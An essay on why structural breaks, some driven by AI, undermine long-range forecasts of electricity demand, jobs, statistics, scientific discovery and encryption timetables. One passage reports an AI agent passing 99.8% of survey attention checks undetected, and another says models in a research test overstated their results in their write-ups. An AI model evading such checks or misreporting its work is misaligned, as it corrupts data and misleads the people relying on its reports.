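Utilities have badly misjudged demand before, for reasons unrelated to AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, planners in the Pacific Northwest expected demand to keep doubling about every ten years and to outgrow what the region's dams could supply. In the 1970s, the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of local public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants. Higher energy prices, recessions and conservation followed the oil shock of 1973, and demand grew much more slowly than planners had expected.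 The plants also ran far over budget, which pushed up electricity prices and reduced demand further. The agency finished only one of the five. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal default in American history.

American electricity use grew by 7.4% a year in the 1960s, 4.2% in the 1970s and 3.0% in the 1980s, according to Wilson and colleagues. A forecaster who extended the 1960s trend would have overestimated use in 1980 by 35% and use in 1990 by about 100%. If PJM's 2026 forecast for 2036 is correct, its 2021 forecast for that year was 30% too low. The oil shock and AI caused errors of similar size, so the electricity case is weak evidence that AI is unusually disruptive.

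Planners in the 1970s and in 2021 both assumed that demand would keep growing at its recent rate, which was fast in the 1970s and slow in 2021. Utilities now expect fast growth again, and they could repeat the Washington mistake if AI companies cut their spending. Some utilities protect themselves with contracts. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, requires its largest new customers to sign for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. But a power station can run for forty years, and Wilson and Meyer found that many forecasts don't account for customers who leave later.

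### Revised forecasts and measured errors

Nobody can measure the error in PJM's 2021 forecast for 2036 until that year. If demand falls short of the newer forecast, the 2021 one may turn out to be better. But the two forecasts differ by 67.4 gigawatts, so at least one must be wrong by 33.7 gigawatts or more, which is 15% of even the higher forecast. A planner who relied on either figure without a wide interval around it was too confident.

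It is also unclear how much of the revision is due to AI. Data centres account for about 55% of the growth in the 2025 national forecast, and the rest comes from factories, oil and gas production, electric vehicles and other uses. No public utility forecast separates AI from other computing. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2024 that AI would make up 70% of new data-centre demand by 2030. If that share applies to the utilities' 90 gigawatts, AI accounts for about 63 gigawatts, more than twice the total growth utilities expected in 2022.

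These data centres run moderate AI, although some investors may be betting on superhuman AI. The forecasts changed because companies spent money on AI, and they would have changed just as much if the AI had been useless. Moderate AI can therefore upset a long-range forecast before it measurably affects productivity, as long as enough people expect it to be profitable. Statisticians call a lasting change in how demand behaves a structural break, but forecasters cannot tell one from an investment boom with only a few years of data.

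The disruption is also concentrated in a few places. Six regions account for more than 80% of the national growth in the 2025 forecasts. Between 2022 and 2025, the forecast of peak demand in 2030 rose by 63% in Texas and fell by 8% in Florida Power & Light's territory. Even within Pennsylvania, between its 2021 and 2026 forecasts, PJM raised the expected annual growth in peak demand from 0.7% to 6.4% around Allentown and Harrisburg and lowered it from 0.9% to 0.1% around Altoona and Erie.

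## When the patterns and statistics behind forecasts change

A structural break damages forecasts most when it changes the average of a series. Suppose annual employment growth in some occupation has averaged 2% for decades, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A forecaster who predicts 2% every year will be too high about as often as too low.

Now suppose a new technology lowers the average to zero and the forecaster doesn't notice. The forecasts are 2 points too high on average, which is twice the normal yearly variation, so about 98% of them are too high. A ten-year forecast made just before the break has employment growing by 22%, when on average it doesn't grow at all. New data correct the mistake only slowly. If the forecaster averages *n* years from before the break and *k* years from after it, the remaining error is

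shift × *n*/(*n* + *k*)

With 30 years of data from before the change and 10 from after it, the forecast is still 1.5 percentage points too high. If the technology had made growth more erratic around the same 2%, the errors would have been larger but still have roughly cancelled out.

### Why shifted averages do the damage

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that shifts in averages are the main reason economic forecasts fail, meaning that they do much worse than the model's past record suggested. A model can leave out important causes and still forecast about as well as it fitted the past, as long as the averages of those causes stay the same, but even a model that described the past perfectly will fail if the average shifts.

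Many economic models make this worse because they assume that the economy returns to normal. If unemployment is above its usual level, for example, the model predicts that it will fall. After a break, the usual level has changed, but the model keeps predicting a return to the old one, so its forecasts are repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

Other changes are harder to notice and less harmful to forecasts. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated a small economy of two variables 1,000 times. Halfway through each run, he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that linked each variable to past values, but kept the variables' averages the same. Standard tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Forecasts from a model that missed the change would not be systematically too high or too low, but a government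 that used the model to choose a policy could get the direction of the policy's effects wrong.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a different reason for distrusting fitted relationships. People base their decisions partly on the rules they face, so when a government changes the rules, people change their behaviour and the old relationships stop holding. The classic example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, high inflation went with low unemployment, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if a government chose permanently higher inflation, workers and companies would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to its earlier level.

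Economists call this the Lucas critique. Hendry accepts that relationships change but denies that this explains most forecast failures. In his analysis, changed reactions do little harm to forecasts, while shifted averages do a lot. The critique matters more for conditional forecasts about policy, such as how many people would take up a retraining grant in 2036. Past take-up is a poor guide if AI has changed which skills are worth learning. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists structural breaks and the Lucas critique among the difficulties of predicting AI's effect on work.

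### What protection costs

Castle and colleagues compare the remedies for shifted averages to insurance. A forecaster can add the model's latest error to its next forecast or rely more on recent data. Either method stops forecasts from repeatedly missing in the same direction, but makes them less precise in normal times because recent data contain more noise.

Using only recent data adds a lot of error to long-range forecasts. In the example above, the forecaster could estimate average growth from the last year, the last five years or the last thirty. The table shows the typical error for each choice in the level of employment ten years ahead, in percentage points, if yearly departures from average growth are independent.

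| Data used | No break | Five years after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Last 5 years | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Last 30 years | 3.7 | 17.1 |

Using five years of data raises the typical error by half if nothing has changed, but cuts it by two-thirds if the average has shifted. A forecaster who sees even a 10% chance of such a shift should probably use five years of data.

Weighting the data can account only for breaks that have already happened. If AI lowers the average in 2030, no weighting could have helped a forecaster who published in 2026. The forecaster can only widen the interval and publish updates as new data arrive.

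### Ten-year forecasts of 800 occupations

Students, careers advisers and state governments use the ten-year projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes every year for about 800 American occupations. The bureau projects the labour force, then the whole economy, then employment in about 300 industries. It divides each industry's jobs among occupations, so that

jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry's jobs × occupation's share of them)

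AI can affect either term. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035. It expects employment in utilities to grow by 9.8%, partly because data centres need electricity. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, partly because software will take over routine work.

The bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. Because it assumes full employment, its projections cannot show mass unemployment, whatever AI does. If AI made every industry equally more productive, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. AI could change the projections if it raised productivity more in some industries than in others, but the bureau says it has no data to support such differences.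 The bureau warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for particular technologies only when it has what its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* calls "convincing evidence". Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this caution with two earlier cases. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving lorries to put drivers out of work. The bureau made no adjustment, and the number of heavy-lorry drivers rose from 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. For workers who processed photographs, the bureau adjusted its projection before past data showed a decline, because digital cameras were already replacing film. It projected that employment would fall by 23.6% between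 2004 and 2014, but it fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

The photography forecast got the direction right but the size badly wrong, which seems to be typical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that, for 2014 to 2024, the bureau had correctly projected whether 86% of occupational groups would grow or shrink. But *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that the bureau's projections have historically understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists grew by 553%, against a projected 23%. Some understatement is unavoidable, because even an ideal forecaster would leave out changes that nobody could foresee, but a factor of two or three is large enough to matter to someone choosing a career.

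The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections changed little in a year when the share of freelance projects that AI could complete rose more than sixfold. In the previous set, for 2024 to 2034, the bureau already expected office and administrative support jobs to shrink by 3.9% and sales jobs by 2.0%, compared with 1.4% for sales in the new set. The bureau may be right that such progress isn't yet enough to predict how many clerks companies will employ in 2035. Its rule assumes that technology changes jobs slowly, which works in cases like the lorry drivers but makes the bureau react late when employment patterns change abruptly.

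In 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began sorting occupations into four categories of exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that these are not employment forecasts. Three of the five sources behind the categories rate what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, and the other two use more recent records of how people used Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

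Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, according to the Daily Herald. They belong to the office and administrative support group, in which the bureau expects employment to fall by 4.0% over the whole decade. One year in one occupation proves little, but a few more years of similar losses would make the ten-year projection hard to defend.

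### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI has already caused a break concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment since generative AI became widespread among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This estimate allows for shocks to individual companies.

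A simpler comparison without that allowance shows the gap growing from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). By June 2026, young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

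Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and it came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies in Britain with high exposure to AI have also slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions.

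These comparisons rely on what AI could do in each occupation, or on how people use it in general, so they don't show whether the companies that cut hiring were the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) checked this in Denmark by linking a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours. It found the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers any more than other workplaces had. Among workers who used chatbots, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect above 2%.

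This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies buy AI and then stop hiring graduates. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the Danish records end in December 2024, before agents could do much work on their own. Companies might also hire fewer juniors because they expect better AI later. If so, the decline need not be larger at companies already using AI.

Rising interest rates are a competing explanation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In exposed occupations, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates eight months before the release. The data seemed to show a large effect of AI until Frank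 and colleagues allowed for exposed occupations being more sensitive to interest rates, after which the period following ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

Claims for unemployment benefits mostly miss graduates who never found a first job, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier ones to enter jobs exposed to AI, and that gap also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after controlling for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening well after rates peaked. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In some settings, the apparent effect also weakens considerably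 once researchers account for remote work, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026).

### Why this is not yet evidence of a break

A decline in young workers' employment is a break only if it lasts, and similar declines have happened in recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured how much more young people's employment fell in exposed industries than in other industries, compared with the same difference for older workers. They applied the same classification of industries to three periods in 21 states. The relative decline was about 16% by late 2025, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the recession of 2008 and 2009, before generative AI existed.

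The recent decline does differ in one respect. Exposed industries shed both young and older workers in the earlier recessions, but this time older workers' employment held steady or rose slightly. That is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but the estimate for older workers is imprecise. The result also depends on how researchers combine the data. In a national household survey, the relative decline is about 12% when Meng and Chen compare national totals, but only 2%, and indistinguishable from zero, when they weight every combination of occupation and state equally.

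For a ten-year forecast, the cause of the gap matters more than its current size. If high interest rates opened the gap, it should close as rates fall, and the best forecast for 2036 might be a gap of zero. If AI caused a single downward step that is now over, the forecast would be 19%. If the gap keeps widening as fast as it did between July 2025 and June 2026, it will exceed 60%. All three forecasts are compatible with the evidence so far. Frank and colleagues add that AI has improved continuously, so no single date separates the years before AI from those after it, which makes a break harder to locate.

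The bureau's projections might not show the change even if it is real, because they count workers of all ages together. An occupation can lose beginners and gain experienced staff while its total stays the same. But people who are 24 in 2026 will be 34 in 2036, and an occupation that has hired few of them may then be short of experienced workers.

### When a statistic stops measuring the same thing

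Forecasts also fail when the thing of interest stays the same but the number that represents it changes. Many statistics count only what somebody has found or reported:

recorded number = actual number × share recorded

If AI doubles the share of events that get recorded, the statistic doubles even if the number of events stays the same, and this looks like a real break in the pattern. Castle and colleagues note that a wrong value for the latest period affects a forecast in the same way as a shift in the average. Relying on recent data usually protects forecasts against breaks, but in this case it makes them worse.

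Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can use to break into a program, are an example. Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, which finds flaws that people had missed. Many of those flaws had presumably been in the software for years, so a forecaster who used the count to measure software quality would wrongly conclude that it had fallen sharply in a single year.

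The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which means the number exploited grows with the total. At that rate, attackers would exploit fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025, but 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI had mostly added harmless flaws to the records, the share should have fallen. So far, the count has therefore remained a fair guide to how many flaws attackers use, even though it has become a poor measure of how many programmers leave behind.

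Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by tracking exploited flaws instead of recorded ones, but they lose precision because exploited flaws are about seventy times rarer. A software company with 500 recorded flaws would expect about seven exploited ones, and chance alone could easily make that four or ten. The figures also arrive late, since attackers may use a flaw months after it is recorded, and they leave out attacks that go unnoticed.

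Counts of scientific papers have a similar problem. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), by arXiv's staff, reports more "thin papers of narrow scope". If submissions kept doubling every two years, arXiv would receive about 1.3 million a month in 2036, 32 times as many as in 2026, but we shouldn't expect scientific progress to increase by the same factor.

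On October 1 the server limited each person to two submissions a month. The Lucas critique applies again here, because researchers may respond to the new rule by combining thin papers, submitting through co-authors or posting elsewhere. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). A later fall could mean less research, fewer thin papers or more papers on other sites.

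A forecaster could weight papers by how often others cite them, but citations take years to build up, and AI can write the citing papers too. Paying experts to grade a random sample each year would give a better measure. But the experts' standards could change as AI papers become common, so they would also have to regrade some old papers each time to keep the grades comparable across years.

Surveys are at risk in a different way, because AI can answer them. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online questionnaires while keeping to an invented age, education and set of opinions. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) reports that the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. This shows that AI can answer surveys undetected,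 but it doesn't show how often that happens. People who are paid for each questionnaire they complete have a financial reason to use AI.

If AI supplies a share *c* of the answers, the survey measures

(1 − *c*) × people's average answer + *c* × AI's average answer

Suppose half of all people support a policy, but 80% of AI-generated survey answers favor it. If AI's share of the answers rises from zero to 10% over five years, measured support rises from 50% to 53%. A forecaster who extended that trend for another ten years would predict 59%, even though no person had changed their mind. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error comes from the AI answers and not from chance.

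Survey companies can make their surveys much harder for AI to contaminate by choosing people from lists of addresses and interviewing them in person or by phone. The American household survey behind the official unemployment rate already does this. But interviews cost far more than online questionnaires, and many people refuse them. Lee points out that response rates to government surveys have been declining, which causes other errors if those who refuse differ from those who answer.

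Changing the survey method also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. People answer an interviewer differently than they answer an online survey, so a jump in the year of the switch could come from the method or from a real change in opinion. Statisticians can separate the two by running both surveys side by side for a few years, if they start before AI has contaminated the online one. Otherwise they would also need to know how many of the online answers came from AI, and the attention checks failed to detect those answers.

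## AI-assisted research and the forecasting of technology

Better statistics would only partly help people who forecast technology, because technology depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this puts much of the future out of reach. His target was historicism, his word for theories such as Marx's that claim to foresee the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned as follows:

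1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there could be no theoretical history corresponding to theoretical physics, and that historicism's aim was therefore impossible. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface, where he wrote that he had shown this "for strictly logical reasons". The logic supports his claim that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge. Someone who could state today what scientists will discover in 2040 would already know it, so it would no longer be a discovery in 2040. Popper applied this argument to calculating machines as well as people.

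The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned the argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the man who made the prediction invents it by describing the rim, spokes and hub. MacIntyre's version is narrower than Popper's because it covers only discoveries that consist of a radically new concept. He also thought that much of social life remained predictable, including anything that follows a schedule or a stable statistical pattern.

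The usual reply is that people can often forecast when discoveries will come, or how many, without knowing what they will contain. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and anyone since then could have given odds on a proof by a certain date without knowing how the proof would go. For decades, chipmakers forecast faster chips before they had designs for them.

Popper allowed conditional predictions and ruled out foresight only where new knowledge would affect the outcome. According to Mises Wire, some of Marx's defenders read him as making conditional predictions, describing tendencies that are not inevitable.

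The reply is good, but forecasting a rate of discovery from past data works only while the rate stays fairly steady. Popper distinguished laws, which always hold, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He warned that a trend could last for centuries and still change within a decade. AI that does research changes the conditions behind the past rate of discovery.

### How many problems, and which ones

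Suppose a field has 100 open problems, and researchers have an independent 2% chance of solving each one in any year (these figures are invented). Over ten years they solve an average of

100 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 18

with a standard deviation of about 4. A forecaster who cannot name one problem that researchers will solve can still give a narrow range for the total. If AI raises the yearly chance to 10%, the average becomes 65. A forecaster who thinks the old and new rates equally likely would expect about 42, with a standard deviation of about 24, six times as large as before. The uncertainty grows so much because one tool affects every problem at once, just as AI spending affects every proposed data centre.

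AI can also change which problems researchers solve first. People tend to judge a problem's difficulty by how long others have failed to solve it. This was a poor guide in 2026, when AI helped settle two major open problems in mathematics but AI agents still failed most freelance projects. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

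A surprising advance is evidence of bad forecasting only if someone recorded a forecast beforehand. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. One question cannot establish that either group was miscalibrated, and doing well in a contest is different from doing research, but both groups badly underestimated how soon AI would do well at mathematics.

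A computer can check a mathematical proof or counterexample, so AI can make many attempts and keep whatever works. A computer cannot as easily check whether a research question is worth asking. This difference could help forecasters because it suggests that AI will advance fastest where answers are easy to check, but it doesn't indicate when those advances will come. P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture were still open in late November, although a computer could check a proof of either.

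### The timetable for replacing today's encryption

Attacks on codes are also easy to check, because a successful one recovers the key. Much of the internet's security depends on two methods that let computers agree on secret keys and verify signatures. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography on a related kind of problem. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. The date of the first attack therefore matters long before it arrives:

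latest safe date to switch = date of the attack − years the data must stay secret

If the attack comes in 2045 and a hospital's records must stay private for 25 years, the hospital should have switched in 2020. Some government secrets must be kept for 75 years or more, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

Plans of this kind went wrong before AI could do mathematics. SMBlog recounts that in 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, worried about quantum computers, it advised anyone who had not yet moved to save their money for the next change.

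In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements for quantum-vulnerable encryption, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. A presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the target for completing the federal switch (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). In June 2026, an executive order gave the most sensitive federal systems earlier deadlines, the end of 2030 for keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. Keys are more urgent because an attacker can store messages now and decrypt them later, but can't forge a signature until a working attack exists.

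NIST's detailed plan followed on October 27, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030, which means that anyone still using them does so at their own risk, and forbid them under its standards after 2035. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the deprecation covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size.

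Some organisations intend to move faster. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029, and that Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan have set milestones between 2028 and 2030. Microsoft has warned that a quantum computer able to break today's methods might appear within five years.

The plan also includes a forecast of how quickly institutions can change. NIST estimates that adoption could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Counting from the 2024 standards, adoption could finish between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 target is near the optimistic end. The same article cites a government audit of 24 federal agencies, none of which had fully carried out the three preparatory practices examined.

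### The lattice results

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in such a grid is easy for someone who knows a secret description of it and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard for everyone else. The standards use structured lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern. The pattern makes the methods more efficient, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

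AI had already changed the list of possible replacements in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature method that NIST was considering. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. For HAWK's smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew it, which undid any forecast that it would become a standard.

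On November 30 Anthropic published a more general result, a new quantum attack on structured lattices. Two weeks earlier it had shown the work to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks, which are themselves hopelessly impractical, need far fewer.

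The attack matters because of how its cost grows. Cryptographers had believed that the cost of breaking a lattice rose roughly exponentially with its size, *n*. For lattices of a certain kind, the new attack's cost rises only quasi-polynomially, which is much slower. In a simplified form that leaves out large constants, the two costs are

2^*n* and *n*^(log₂ *n*)

Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the exponential running time by 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, and the quasi-polynomial running time by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get their extra security by adding more blocks of that size, and the improvement applies only as the blocks themselves grow.

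CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. Nobody knows whether it will ever need less computation than the attacks that the standards already allow for. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which lack the exploitable pattern. Anthropic also reported no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. However, CIRG notes that other researchers recently found slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. They built on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some problems are. A forecast of how long lattice encryption will last therefore has to allow for results in neighbouring fields.

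The panel recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break today's methods than to run the new attack. It also advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to design systems that let them replace a broken method quickly. All of this advice makes a plan depend less on correctly forecasting which mathematics will remain secure.

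### Which dates moved

NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to accelerate their planned switch and called for new projections of how long today's methods will remain adequate. Thirty-seven days after publishing its timetable for retiring those methods, NIST also said it would soon publish a faster one, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

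| Part of the plan | October 27 | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement standards | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and others | Unchanged |
| Deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems | End of 2030 and 2031 | Unchanged |
| Retiring the old methods | Deprecated after 2030, forbidden after 2035 | NIST preparing a faster timetable |
| Time needed to switch | 10 to 20 years | No new estimate |
| Main reason for hurry | Future quantum computers | AI discoveries as well |

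The lattice attack probably did not cause the acceleration, because it weakens confidence in the replacements, which is if anything a reason to switch more carefully. Unpublished discoveries are a more likely cause. On December 2 the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies call the AI models "Super Intelligence", although the models fit the definition of moderate AI. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies endorsed the call to switch as soon as possible.

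The agencies did not name the affected methods, so outsiders have tried to infer them from the NSA's advice. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, perhaps because of an attack that needs no quantum computer. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. SMBlog infers from the continued approval of RSA that AI has not made progress on factoring. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken the methods it wants removed.

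If Valsorda is right, planners had prepared for the wrong kind of attack. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that a quantum computer will break today's methods by 2040, and an independent 15% chance that AI will find an attack that runs on ordinary computers (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.70 × 0.85 = 40.5%

Engineers can at least estimate the 30% by extrapolating from past progress in quantum hardware, but there is hardly any record for estimating the 15%, and secrecy may prevent one from forming. Soghoian cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed that the agency get a "first look" at any future findings. Forecasters could then no longer use published research to judge how fast discoveries were being made.

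NIST may have to revise a date for retiring old encryption methods within weeks of a new mathematical result from AI. The estimate of 10 to 20 years for the whole switch may hold up better, because organizations must still replace equipment and train staff. AI could shorten that too by finding and rewriting old code, but an agency with no inventory of its systems would still be slow. The retirement dates are also decisions rather than pure forecasts, and officials had already brought some forward in June because of quantum computers.

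### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of AI's own abilities are more likely to be made unreliable by AI-assisted research than forecasts about encryption, because a discovery about AI can directly speed up further discoveries. The independent evaluator METR (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to measure part of this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

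Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but the estimate covers one company over a short period, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to other work.

Epoch AI's October test, in which models tried to match a training method developed by humans, seems to suggest the opposite. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell far short, and Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2% of the human method's gain. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

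Both findings can be true, because most research time does not go on inventing methods. If AI makes a share *s* of researchers' work *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose researchers spend 62.5% of their time writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and AI makes this work five times faster. The project then goes twice as fast, even if AI never has an original idea. Infinitely fast AI would make it only 2.7 times as fast, because people would still do the remaining 37.5% at their old speed. METR's figure measures the progress of models, not the speed of projects, and more computing power also contributes to that progress, so the formula shows only that a doubling does not require inventive AI.

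A forecaster looking ten years ahead also needs to know how long the faster pace will last and whether it will keep rising. If progress runs at twice the old rate for three years and then returns to normal, the decade will bring 13 years of progress at the old rate. If it stays at twice the old rate all decade, the total will be 20 years. If the pace keeps doubling every two years, the total will be 124 years, and AI would almost certainly not remain moderate. METR's evidence is not enough to tell which of these cases will occur. Improvements may also get harder to find as AI gets better, as Hanson argued in 1998.

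### Ideas waiting for tests

In most sciences, AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up experiments. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

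These are scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Google also has an interest in favorable results because it sells AI, though a growing backlog is not an especially favorable one. The backlog could have grown because scientists now write down weak ideas they would once have dismissed. But we would also expect it to grow if ideas had become easier to produce while laboratory time remained scarce. Laboratory time would then limit research, much as bottlenecks limit growth in the wider economy.

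Suppose a laboratory has 100 new ideas a year, can test 80, and finds that 10% of those work. It produces 8 useful results a year, and its backlog grows by 20 ideas. If AI only doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still produces 8 useful results, and its backlog grows by 120 a year. If AI helps it choose which ideas to test, so that 15% of tests succeed, it produces 12.
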